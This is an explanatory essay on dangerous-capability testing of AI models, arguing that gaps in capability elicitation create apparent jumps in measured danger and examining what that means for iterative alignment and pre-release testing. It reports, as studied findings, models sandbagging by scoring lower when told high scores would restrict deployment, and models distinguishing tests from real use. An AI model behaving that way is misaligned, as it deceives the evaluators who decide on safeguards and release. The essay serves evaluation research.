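# How gaps in capability elicitation make AI danger appear to jump

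## What capability tests measure and why late discoveries look like jumps

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent groups also run them. The score depends on the model, but also on how the testers phrase the task, which tools they supply, and how long they let the model work. Later testers with better methods often get a higher score from the same model, which looks like a sudden advance on a chart of measured danger.

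Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score the same model would get with better elicitation. A jump in scores that comes from better elicitation of an unchanged model is a false discontinuity. Telling false jumps from real ones matters because much AI safety planning assumes that danger grows gradually enough for people to notice it in time.

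### What the tests are for and when they happen

Testers use stand-in tasks rather than letting a model attack, say, a real power grid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Staff begin with threat modelling, which means writing down plausible ways someone could use a model to do severe harm. They then assemble tasks that represent the abilities those routes require and set a threshold of concern at a specific score on the tasks.

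Developers can run such a test at many points in a model's life. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides development into stages. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. During post-training, developers refine it for particular uses, alternating between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Then they build it into a product, release it and keep updating it. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, the company runs evaluations throughout training and deployment. The tests just before release usually matter most, because the company can still hold the model back.

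Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks rely largely on if-then commitments, in which the developer adds a stated protection or stops if a model reaches a stated level of capability. In 2025, OpenAI's framework required safeguards at its High level and a halt to further development at its Critical level until the safeguards met a stricter standard. Meta's framework ruled out release at its own High level. xAI and Magic defined their thresholds as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

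Often, though, a low score is the useful result for a company. Shah and colleagues say they would typically use these evaluations to argue that a model lacks the abilities needed for misuse and so needs no special protections. They call this an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. A low score therefore spares the company the extra work that a high score would bring, but it is harder to trust.

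### How testers draw an ability out

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find a security flaw in a 4,000-line program. They first have to choose which checkpoint to test. Checkpoints are copies of the model that engineers save at intervals during training. If the testers use the checkpoint from 1 May and the developer releases the one from 20 May, the score is for a model with 19 days less training than the one the public will use.

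Small changes in the prompt, the text that sets the task, can also matter a great deal. Bengio and colleagues cite the example of models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. They call this an "emergent" capability, one that appears suddenly and is hard to predict. It is also a very simple case of elicitation.

A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model without a scaffold reads its input and answers once, but a scaffold lets it run a program, read the error message, write itself a note and try something else.

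The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, the model might run out before it finished reading the program, while with two million it could read everything and try dozens of ideas. If the model fails on the small budget, the cause may mainly be the budget rather than a lack of ability.

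Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. The testers might fine-tune the model on a few hundred worked cases of finding similar flaws. They might also fine-tune it to stop refusing, because companies train their models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines every task scores zero regardless of its ability.

A capability score comes from running one test on one checkpoint, with one elicitation method and one compute budget. All of these can improve later. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pre-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. A growing part of what a model can do therefore depends on choices that someone can revisit without repeating the main training run.

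### Why success proves more than failure

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the clearest form of the argument about what follows from a test result. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about the safety of advanced AI, but the argument doesn't depend on that outlook. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much, so the result sets a lower bound on its ability that no later test can lower.

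When a model fails a test, either it can't do the task or the testers didn't find the way to get it to do the task. To rule out the second explanation, testers would have to know that their elicitation was as good as it could be, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled method for finding that out. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one security benchmark, and 71% after another team built a new scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart also worry about in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe but still be able to complete the whole task when given good instructions.

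A failed test is still evidence that a model lacks an ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the method reveals the ability in models that have it, which testers don't know. As a hypothetical example, suppose testers start with a 50% probability that a model can do some task. If their method reveals the ability in only 30% of the models that have it, a failed test lowers that probability to about 41%. If the method reveals it in 95% of them, a failed test lowers the probability to about 5%.

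A third possible explanation for a low score is that the model performed below its ability, which is called sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would restrict their deployment. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which has made reliable testing before release harder. These are laboratory findings and may not carry over to every real evaluation. But if a model is sandbagging, extra work on prompts and tools may not raise its score to match its ability.

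A company worried about misuse, though, only needs to know what criminals could get a model to do, which may be less than the most it could ever do. If the company's own testers are better at elicitation than the criminals, their failure is reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart grant this in principle, since evaluators may have advantages that outsiders lack, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it for dangerous skills. Shah and colleagues similarly give red teams, the groups that play the attacker, extra advantages because a real attacker might put in far more effort.

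But the advantage lasts only while attackers lack the same access. Once a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a thief takes them, attackers have nearly the same access as the testers. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may well not match a state. The reply also fails for a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, which might use abilities that no human tester had found. An inability argument can thus be decent evidence about a named class of attacker over a limited period, but it is much weaker as a claim about the model itself.

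Passing a test also shows only that the model can do the task in the test, which may be easier or tidier than the real one. Bengio and colleagues use the term evaluation gap for the failure of pre-release tests to predict real-world usefulness or risk, and many of their examples are of tests that overstate what a model can do. Some models have trained on the benchmark's own questions. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that worked but still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The evaluation gap is broader than the elicitation gap and often makes models look more capable than they are, whereas the elicitation gap makes them look less capable. Anyone who tries to correct for both by raising every score a little will overstate some dangers and still miss others.

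### One model, two scores

A hypothetical example shows how the false jump arises. In March, a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks, and the model completes 10. The developer then releases it. In June, an outside team runs the same tasks on the same checkpoint with a better scaffold, and the model completes 40.

| Date of test | Model | Scaffold | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Unchanged | Developer's | 10% |
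| June | Unchanged | Outside team's | 40% |

A chart that plots the results by test date shows danger quadrupling in three months, and a reader who extends that trend might expect 70% by September. If the chart used the model's release date instead, both points would be at March, one above the other, and there would be no trend to extend. The distance between them is the part of the elicitation gap that the outside team closed. The full gap may be larger, since 40% is also a lower bound.

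The mistake matters if the company had promised extra safeguards at 30%, because for three months the public had a model that could pass the threshold but lacked those safeguards. That is a real failure even though the jump was false. If the scaffold was invented in June, people could then do things with the model that nobody knew how to do in March. Whether that counts as growth in danger depends on which quantity one tracks.

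Real records rarely separate the causes this clearly. If the outside team had tested only the developer's next model, no one could have told how much of the extra 30 points came from better training and how much from better scaffolding. A test that keeps an old scaffold and a small token budget for years can also produce the opposite error, hiding a real acceleration.

### Continuity and iterative alignment

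Roughly speaking, danger grows continuously when each step follows from the ones before it, and discontinuously when a new system is far more dangerous than earlier ones gave reason to expect. Continuous growth can still be very fast. Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They deliberately set no limit on progress per calendar year, because AI systems that speed up AI research could produce a great deal of progress in a few months.

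MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* quotes another definition, from the research group AI Impacts, under which progress is continuous if a new observation fits the trend one would have extrapolated from past data. The invented case above can be continuous under one definition and discontinuous under the other, because the June score breaks the trend in observations even though the model's underlying capability did not change.

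Iterative alignment means making AI safe by finding and fixing problems in each generation before a more dangerous one arrives. It needs continuity between generations because the lessons of one have to apply to the next. Shah and colleagues reason that if each step is modest, developers can test their methods on current systems, catch the assumptions that break down as capabilities improve, and prepare for the next several increases in scale without having to prepare for an arbitrarily powerful machine. They think they would very likely have missed some major problem if a single step led from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

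OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across most mental work, to arrive in a single sudden jump. Because of that view, it at first withheld its GPT-2 model over fears of misuse. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, partly by releasing it. It acknowledges in the same statement that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

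Critics have disputed both the history and the inference. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its past and argued that the statement biases it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, failing to elicit a dangerous ability would favour release, because testers would have no evidence of that ability. MIRI objects that being able to predict a development does not make it safe if the development is disastrous. That seems right, so continuity is at most a necessary condition for iterative alignment. Developers also need working methods and enough time.

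Several safety frameworks rely on a buffer, expecting a milder precursor ability to appear before the dangerous one and give the developer time to respond. This requires tests that track the abilities as they grow. Barnett and Thiergart warn that an improvement in elicitation could raise both abilities together. The developer would then discover them at the same time, even if the models had been improving smoothly for years.

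## Choosing which quantity is supposed to be continuous

Two people can look at the same test record and disagree about whether danger jumped, because one is thinking of what the model could do and the other of what attackers can do with it. Anyone who claims that progress is continuous therefore needs to say which quantity they mean. It could be the score recorded on a test, the best score anyone could ever get from the model, or the best score a particular actor can get from it today.

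### The quantities in symbols

If we ignore chance variation between runs, a model's measured score on a fixed set of dangerous tasks, scored from 0 to 100, is *S*(*m*, *e*), where *m* is the model and *e* is the elicitation method, including its prompts, tools, fine-tuning and compute budget. Published results often leave out *e*. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about one testing configuration.

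The elicitable capability, *C*(*m*), is the highest value that *S*(*m*, *e*) takes across all possible methods, so it depends only on the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a similar philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin, among others. Under that definition, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *C* is broader because, besides effort, it counts help from tools and prompts that nobody has invented yet.

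The reachable capability, *R*(*m*, *a*, *t*), is the highest value of *S* that actor *a* can get at date *t* using only methods the actor knows and can afford. The actor might be an amateur with a laptop, a criminal group, a state or the company's test team. *R* never exceeds *C*, because the actor's methods are a subset of all possible methods. An attacker's *R* can be lower than the measured score if the testers had better tools, or higher if the attacker has found a method they missed.

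Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the word "reachable" differently. Their reachable capabilities include whatever a system could do after obtaining more affordances for itself, meaning resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access. Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web and find a calculator. They also point out that capabilities have many dimensions, so a weaker model may have abilities that a stronger one lacks. A single score leaves out these differences. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of dangerous-capability testing, makes the same simplification by placing all danger on one scale.

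In these terms, the elicitation gap is

*G*(*m*, *e*) = *C*(*m*) − *S*(*m*, *e*)

So *S* = *C* − *G* for any test. Subtracting an earlier test from a later one, and writing Δ for the change, gives

Δ*S* = Δ*C* − Δ*G*

The change in the measured score (Δ*S*) equals the change in elicitable capability (Δ*C*) minus the change in the gap. If the model is the same in both tests, Δ*C* is zero and every extra point comes from a smaller gap. If a new model is 15 points more capable but the testers' methods have fallen 15 points further behind, the score doesn't change. Testers observe only Δ*S*, so they can't determine from the formula alone how much capability or the gap changed.

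### Three models and a better method

Suppose a developer trains three models in succession, with elicitable capabilities of 20, 30 and 40. Its old test method elicits half of what each model can do, so it would record 10, 15 and 20. But before testing the third model, the team adopts a new scaffold that elicits everything the model can do.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitable capability | 20 | 30 | 40 |
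| Score with the old method | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Gap with the old method | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Score in the published record | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Score after re-scoring with the new method | 20 | 30 | 40 |

From the first model to the second, elicitable capability rises by 10 and the gap widens by 5, so the score rises by 5. From the second to the third, elicitable capability again rises by 10, but the gap shrinks from 15 to zero, so the score rises by 25. The second increase in the score is five times the first, although elicitable capability rose by the same amount each time.

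If the team had kept the old method, the record would have shown a steady gain of 5 points per model, with no jump but only half the true rate of growth. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the general problem as a "capability elicitation frontier", meaning that as models improve, elicitation methods have to improve with them to draw out everything the models can do. A fixed method makes scores comparable but may measure less and less of what the models can do.

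Re-scoring means running the new scaffold on the first two models as well. The scores are then 20, 30 and 40, and the jump disappears. In this example, re-scoring recovers elicitable capability exactly only because the new scaffold is assumed to leave no gap. With real models, it gives better lower bounds.

Re-scoring may also leave some of the jump in place. Shah and colleagues note that some techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning), only help models above a certain scale. If the new scaffold did nothing for the first model, the re-scored series would be 10, 30, 40. The team would then have to work out whether that model lacked the ability or needed a different scaffold. When both the model and the method have changed, working out how much each contributed to a jump is a separate problem.

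### What the evidence for smooth progress covers

Shah and colleagues make the most detailed case for continuity relative to inputs, relying partly on studies that predict benchmark scores. Owen (2024) extrapolated scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in training compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. Results on single tasks are less regular, but Shah and colleagues found that most reported jumps don't exceed 50 points, and they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%.

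But many of these studies keep the scaffold fixed to isolate the effect of scale. In the three-model example, they would measure the row 10, 15, 20. That row is smooth, and so is the row of elicitable capability, but the first being smooth doesn't guarantee that the second is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that including improvements in scaffolding might reveal larger jumps. They add that post-training methods can yield gains with relatively little compute, which makes the problem worse for a definition based on inputs. If a few weeks of engineering raise a score from 15 to 40, the jump is large relative to the effort.

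The scoring rule can also create apparent jumps, even when elicitation stays the same. Imagine an attack with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A plot of completed attacks therefore shows a jump where a plot of success per step shows small gains. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose work Shah and colleagues review, found that most apparent cases of sudden emergence in one large benchmark involved this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

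The smoother chart is not always the right one. For example, an intruder who completes 19 of 20 steps has not broken in. Shah and colleagues say that the uneven measure is often the one people care about, and that choosing a smooth one after seeing the jump may be hindsight bias.

### When the jump is real for an attacker

Calling a discontinuity false means only that the model did not jump, and what people can do with it still might. Suppose everyone has been using the old method on the three models, and then an outside team publishes the new scaffold. That day, people with access to the models can reach scores of 20, 30 and 40 instead of 10, 15 and 20. If serious harm becomes possible at 25, two models pass that score at once. The company had scored one of them at 15 and may have released it a year earlier. If it also published that model's weights, it can't take them back.

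Shah and colleagues single out as potentially destabilising a technique that is found outside the company and works through ordinary paid access, because it could suddenly give a wide range of users abilities that never went through safety testing. Barnett and Thiergart report how large the change can be: with the new scaffold and several attempts, GPT-4 Turbo exploited every memory flaw in the benchmark. They also mention benchmarks on which an unchanged model's scores have risen steadily, so better elicitation can also produce gradual gains.

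More recent evidence supports this. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called AgentFlow. Its researchers held a model fixed and compared publicly ranked harnesses on 89 computer tasks, and pass rates ranged from 20% to 80%. The project's automated search for better harnesses, using a model with public weights, also found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, all of which the vendor confirmed.

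That search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, which is more computing power than most amateurs can get. But using a finished scaffold takes much less skill than inventing one, and Riegler and colleagues argue that scaffolds become commodities once someone publishes them. They think the need for expertise is a barrier for the typical attacker but mostly irrelevant for states and organised criminals. Publishing a scaffold can therefore produce a jump in capability for some actors and only a small gain for others. If a public scaffold scores 40, a state team that had privately reached 35 gains 5 points, while an amateur who was stuck at 20 gains 20 points.

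Reachable capability can also jump without any improvement in methods. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a trained system in cold storage, which can't act as a chatbot until someone loads and runs it. Releasing or stealing the model makes it usable in a day. New permissions have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that access to cloud accounts would let an AI system allocate computing resources to itself or increase its own privileges. This is why Sharkey and colleagues want audits whenever a developer expands what a system can access, even if the system stays the same.

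### Capability overhang

Abilities that a model has but that nobody can yet draw out are often called a capability overhang. The overhang at a given date is *C* minus the highest *R* of any actor. It is smaller than the elicitation gap if someone has already done better than the testers. If the third model could score 40, the company measured 20, and the best outside team has privately reached 32, the elicitation gap is 20 and the overhang is 8. The 12-point difference is ability that the outside team can already draw out and the company doesn't know about.

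OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" differently, to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* therefore proposes wider access to AI tools and more help in using them for real work. A hospital that hasn't bought a good transcription tool adds to this overhang even if everyone knows what the tool can do. Only an overhang of hidden capabilities can produce a false discontinuity.

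Simple scaffolds often improve even strong models, which *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) treats as a puzzle. Early systems that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems used quite simple loops, which kept a set of candidate solutions, expanded them and occasionally discarded the ones that failed a check. It isn't obvious why a model capable of sophisticated mathematics should need that routine imposed from outside. Researchers have also trained models to backtrack by themselves, so a skill that begins in the scaffold can end up inside the model. After that, adding the scaffold may make less difference in tests.

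It is hard to say whether the overhang is growing, because *C* is not observable and so nobody can measure the overhang directly. Developers now train models on large numbers of tasks with checkable answers, which should draw out much of what the models can do on similar tasks. On messier work, where success is hard to check, much more capability may remain unelicited. Companies also move on to the next model quickly, so they study each one less than they could.

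Testers could shrink the overhang by looking harder for better methods. Finding a technique early may prevent a larger surprise later, when models are more capable, but it also makes today's models more useful to attackers if the technique gets out. Riegler and colleagues observe that open harnesses spread both the ability to test and the ability to attack. The case for looking is strongest when testers can keep dangerous details private and still tell the developer what they found.

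### Which series iterative alignment depends on

Iterative alignment needs a milder version of each problem to appear before the severe one. Whether a false discontinuity undermines this approach depends on which quantity has to grow gradually.

One answer is elicitable capability, because it tracks the technology. Shah and colleagues are closest to this view, since their assumption is about general AI capabilities and the inputs that produce them. On this view, the third model's score of 40 would be no reason to expect a leap from the next training run, and it would not undermine the extrapolations that their safety plan relies on. Elicitable capability also seems the right quantity for a model that might act against its developers.

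Developers can't learn from abilities they haven't seen. While the second model was in use, the company believed it had a model at 15, so it looked for the problems expected at 15 and fixed the ones it found. It didn't study the problems that appear at 30, even though a model with that ability was running on its own computers. The hindsight worry about smooth metrics applies here too. The smooth series of 20, 30, 40 became available only after the surprise, so nobody could have used it to predict the surprise.

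Elicitable capability is also hard to define, because it depends on which scaffolds are allowed. Riegler and colleagues tested a small model of 1.2 billion parameters on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine vulnerabilities. Their full pipeline, which included hand-written search patterns, a hand-built set of attack inputs and a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, found all nine. When they disabled the handcrafted parts, the model triggered none of the flaws and identified the right line of code for two. They had tuned the pipeline on these same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other programs, but the comparison shows that conventional software was responsible for almost all of the result. If the definition allows any scaffold, one that contains the answers would give every model a score of 100.

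Testers can deal with the problem of definition by allowing only general-purpose methods and checking how much the pipeline achieves without the model. The complaint about invisibility is harder to answer, but a false discontinuity does leave the developer with an intermediate model to study, which it would not have if elicitable capability had really gone from 15 to 40. In the example, that model is at 30. The company can run the new scaffold on it, study how it fails at that level and check whether its safeguards still work. This late testing helps if the company kept the model and has time to learn from it before the next one arrives, but it does not undo whatever attackers did with the model in the meantime.

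Someone more worried about misuse might choose reachable capability, because harm needs an actor who can use the ability. Shah and colleagues define elicitation for misuse in roughly this way, as finding the score a model could reach with the amount of post-training enhancement a motivated bad actor would carry out. By this standard, publishing a powerful scaffold is a real discontinuity even if every model improved gradually.

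However, reachable capability differs from actor to actor, and some actors keep their methods secret. It can also stay flat for reasons unrelated to safety. A company could withhold a series of increasingly dangerous models, keeping outsiders' reachable capability at zero until release. Outsiders could not infer from the flat line what was coming or whether alignment methods were keeping up.

Some of this goes away if the developer names the strongest attacker it intends to stop and estimates what that attacker could do with the access it will grant. If the model might misbehave by itself, it can count as one of the actors, which brings the term closer to Sharkey and colleagues' usage. Secret methods remain a problem, and Shah and colleagues treat the right amount of elicitation effort as an open question. Reachable capability is a good measure of present danger from a specified source, but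 a poor guide to whether the next model will be safe.

A practical argument for using measured scores is that companies rely on test results to tell them when they have crossed a capability threshold and need stronger safeguards. Suppose the developer in the example has set its threshold at 25. After scores of 10 and 15, it expects 20 next and thinks it has at least one more model before it needs stronger safeguards. If the third model then scores 40, the developer has lost the time it had set aside for preparation, whether the cause was a better model or a better scaffold.

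But a bad test can produce very smooth scores. The old method would have given scores of 10, 15 and 20, all below the threshold, although the second and third models were both beyond it. A company that wanted smooth scores would have a reason to avoid improving its tests. The score of 40 is the first accurate one the company obtained, even though it looks like the failure in the record.

A defender of measured scores can reply that scores need to stay close enough to the real danger for safeguards to arrive in time, even if they don't rise smoothly. In the example, the scores of 10 and 15 were not close enough. This reply seems right, but it shifts attention from the scores to the gap between them and the real danger. If that gap were steady, the scores would still show the rate of growth, and if it were also small, they would give warning at roughly the right level.

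Iterative alignment seems to need both gradual growth in elicitable capability and a small elicitation gap. Gradual growth makes it likely that a milder version of the problem will exist, and a small gap lets developers find it. A false discontinuity is evidence that the milder version existed and the developer missed it. Critics therefore can't use a false discontinuity to show that the technology itself jumps, and a company can't dismiss one by pointing out that the model never changed.

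The damage an elicitation gap does depends on its size relative to the progress between models. In the example, the gap at the second model is 15 points and each new model adds 10, so closing the gap adds one and a half generations of progress at once. A modest safety margin could absorb a gap of 2 points. *Frontier Lag* cites 2024 work by METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks where models act as agents. Training has changed since then, but on those tasks a better elicitation method could have improved results more than a model upgrade.

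Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises of this kind, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. They reason that a sudden gain in one narrow ability does limited harm, since a real attack needs other abilities that haven't improved. A scaffold that helps with only one kind of task would usually be acceptable by this reasoning, but a general-purpose one might not be, because it could improve many abilities at once in several models already in use.

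## Drawing out a model's abilities before release

A developer can narrow the elicitation gap by doing the work before release that outsiders would otherwise do afterwards. METR (2024) described one way to do this in its guidelines for testing whether models can carry out long tasks by themselves. METR had not run a full evaluation under these guidelines when it published them, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Later experiments support some of the guesses and complicate others.

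The procedure needs a development set of tasks and a separate test set. Testers can try any prompt, tool or training method on the development set and study the results. They then score the finished system on the test set. Without this separation, a high score may reflect only tuning, as with Riegler and colleagues' nine planted flaws. If a system does much better on the development set than on the test set, the testers have probably fitted it too closely to the development tasks.

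METR (2024) aimed for an evaluation protocol, published alongside the guidelines, that a small team could finish in about a month on a budget of a few million dollars. That budget is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but a month can be a long delay for a company that is ready to release.

### Getting the model to attempt the task

A model asked to find a security flaw in a program during testing may refuse, claim that a language model can't run code even though it has a command line, or stop and wait for approval from a person who isn't there. METR calls these failures spurious because they have little to do with ability and a small fix removes them. A little fine-tuning usually removes refusals and teaches the model to write commands in the format its tools require. The developer can do this easily, but outsiders may be unable to fine-tune the model. Testers who do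 too little of this work tend to see the model fail even the easiest tasks, or follow instructions less reliably than the previous model did.

Prompting comes next and takes mainly the testers' time. A good prompt includes today's date, how the model's tools work and how much of its token budget is left. If one sentence of general advice would fix failures across many tasks, the testers should have included it.

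The prompt should not supply the ability that the test is meant to measure, though. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating French words into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is fair, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. The same rule helps with the earlier problem of which scaffolds to allow when defining elicitable capability.

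Then the testers add tools. METR's minimum is room for the model to reason in writing, a command line that shows the output of each command, and some way of handling tasks too long for the model to process at once. Building and maintaining these takes engineers. Transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, often show when the tools are faulty. For instance, the model may keep fetching web pages through the command line because the browser doesn't work properly, or it may attempt the wrong task because a bug cut off the end of the instructions.

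### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of results that includes runs of the same model with different scaffolds. In the strongest cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After they controlled for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

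The benefit also depended on the model. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, switching from the leaderboard's general scaffold to one built for research raised some models' scores and lowered others'. A developer that tests a new model only with last year's scaffold may therefore be using one that doesn't suit it. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result if the aim is to find a model's maximum capability.

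By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between METR's own scaffolds and Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI developed for their own models. Many people had expected the companies' scaffolds to beat METR's plainer ones. METR compared them by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. It then resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%.

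The two groups probably disagree because they compared different kinds of scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared scaffolds built for a single benchmark with one particular general scaffold, so a large effect may partly reflect a weak general scaffold. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. METR compared general scaffolds that were all reasonably good. So replacing a poor scaffold can matter a great deal, while swapping one good scaffold for another may not. But METR tested only two models in this experiment, on its own suite of tasks. A scaffold designed for hacking could still make a large difference to hacking.

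METR's checks also show how to detect a bad scaffold. When Claude Code or Codex did much worse than expected on a task, METR read the transcripts and sometimes found that the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. GPT-5 often ended its runs with Codex by offering more help, although no user was present. Claude Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, judged its solution to be poor, and submitted it anyway. The first problem is a bug in the test, but the other two might disappear with a better prompt.

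Testers can also let the model try more than once. The model can either propose several actions at each step, with a second model picking the best, or make several complete attempts, with the testers keeping the best. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of tries, and testers need a way to recognise a good one. This is easy if the task is to crash a program but much harder if it is to write a sound laboratory plan.

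A single run per task is rarely enough. METR warns in its protocol that results can vary a lot between runs, even with the same agent and prompt at the least random setting. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, testers should check whether the software sometimes crashes or whether a lucky guess can earn a high score.

### Fine-tuning on the task itself

Fine-tuning a model to be good at a dangerous task, rather than just to stop refusing it, requires either worked examples of good answers or a reliable way to score the model's own attempts. In a field like biological weapons, only a few specialists can provide either, and the resulting model is dangerous to keep.

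Fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do a task best with a strategy humans don't use, so training it to imitate people could hold it back. The training might also need more examples than the testers have. If the fine-tuned model scores no better than whoever wrote the examples, testers should suspect that the score reflects that person's ability rather than the model's.

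### Reading failures and deciding when to stop

After each round on the development set, testers have to read the failed attempts and work out what went wrong. METR wants them to fix spurious failures even when they first appear during the final test. They can repair the problem and run the task again, correct the mistake and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, METR calls the failure real. Testers should try to reduce such failures during development, but they leave them in the final score.

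Some failures are harder to classify because the obvious fix would hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on this task but cause mistakes on others. METR calls this a tradeoff and lets testers either correct such failures wherever they appear or make a reasonable effort to fix them during development and accept the ones that remain.

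A spurious failure should be an error the model makes repeatedly in the same direction, and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a little training could fix that bias, but if it errs in both directions, it is probably just bad at judging difficulty.

Giving up too early is one avoidable failure. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), agents on long hacking tasks sometimes wrote in their notes that a goal was impossible, then achieved it later in the same run. Testers therefore shouldn't treat an agent's statement that it can't do something as a measure of its abilities.

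Reading transcripts is slow because a single long research task can produce more than 4 million characters, according to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). Asking another model for a general critique doesn't work well, because the model concentrates on whatever stands out near the end. The paper's solution is to make the reviewing model fill in a separate section on each stage of the work, and to give it a computer to repeat suspicious calculations. Some errors, such as a wrong unit or test data that leaked into training, only show up when someone recalculates the result.

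Testers also need to check the successful runs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to search for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 16 inputs in order. The agent received full marks for reproducing a 60-comparison network that was already public, although it had recalled the network rather than found it by searching. If testers correct for every unlucky failure but never question a lucky success, their score will be too high. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that its method can err in both directions, since testers may overlook a fixable failure or wrongly excuse a real one.

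METR's rule for stopping has two parts. Testers must have fixed or patched every spurious failure in the development set. They must also have either dealt with all the major kinds of failure or dealt with the five most important and found that new kinds keep appearing. The last option limits the work, but it gives little evidence of how much ability remains hidden. If new kinds of failure keep appearing after five repairs, a sixth might help just as much.

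METR therefore also asks the more demanding question of whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team later tests this declaration by trying to do so.

In 2024, outside evaluators had about ten days with OpenAI's o1, which was too little time to confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised its performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Shah and colleagues expect that there will always be some further way to improve a score, so they doubt that testers could ever reach a natural stopping point. They suggest that a conservative standard would be for testers to put in more effort than a likely attacker, but that this is probably too conservative to be a good use of safety resources.

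### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR measured how much several of these steps added for one family of models. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had levelled off. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents.

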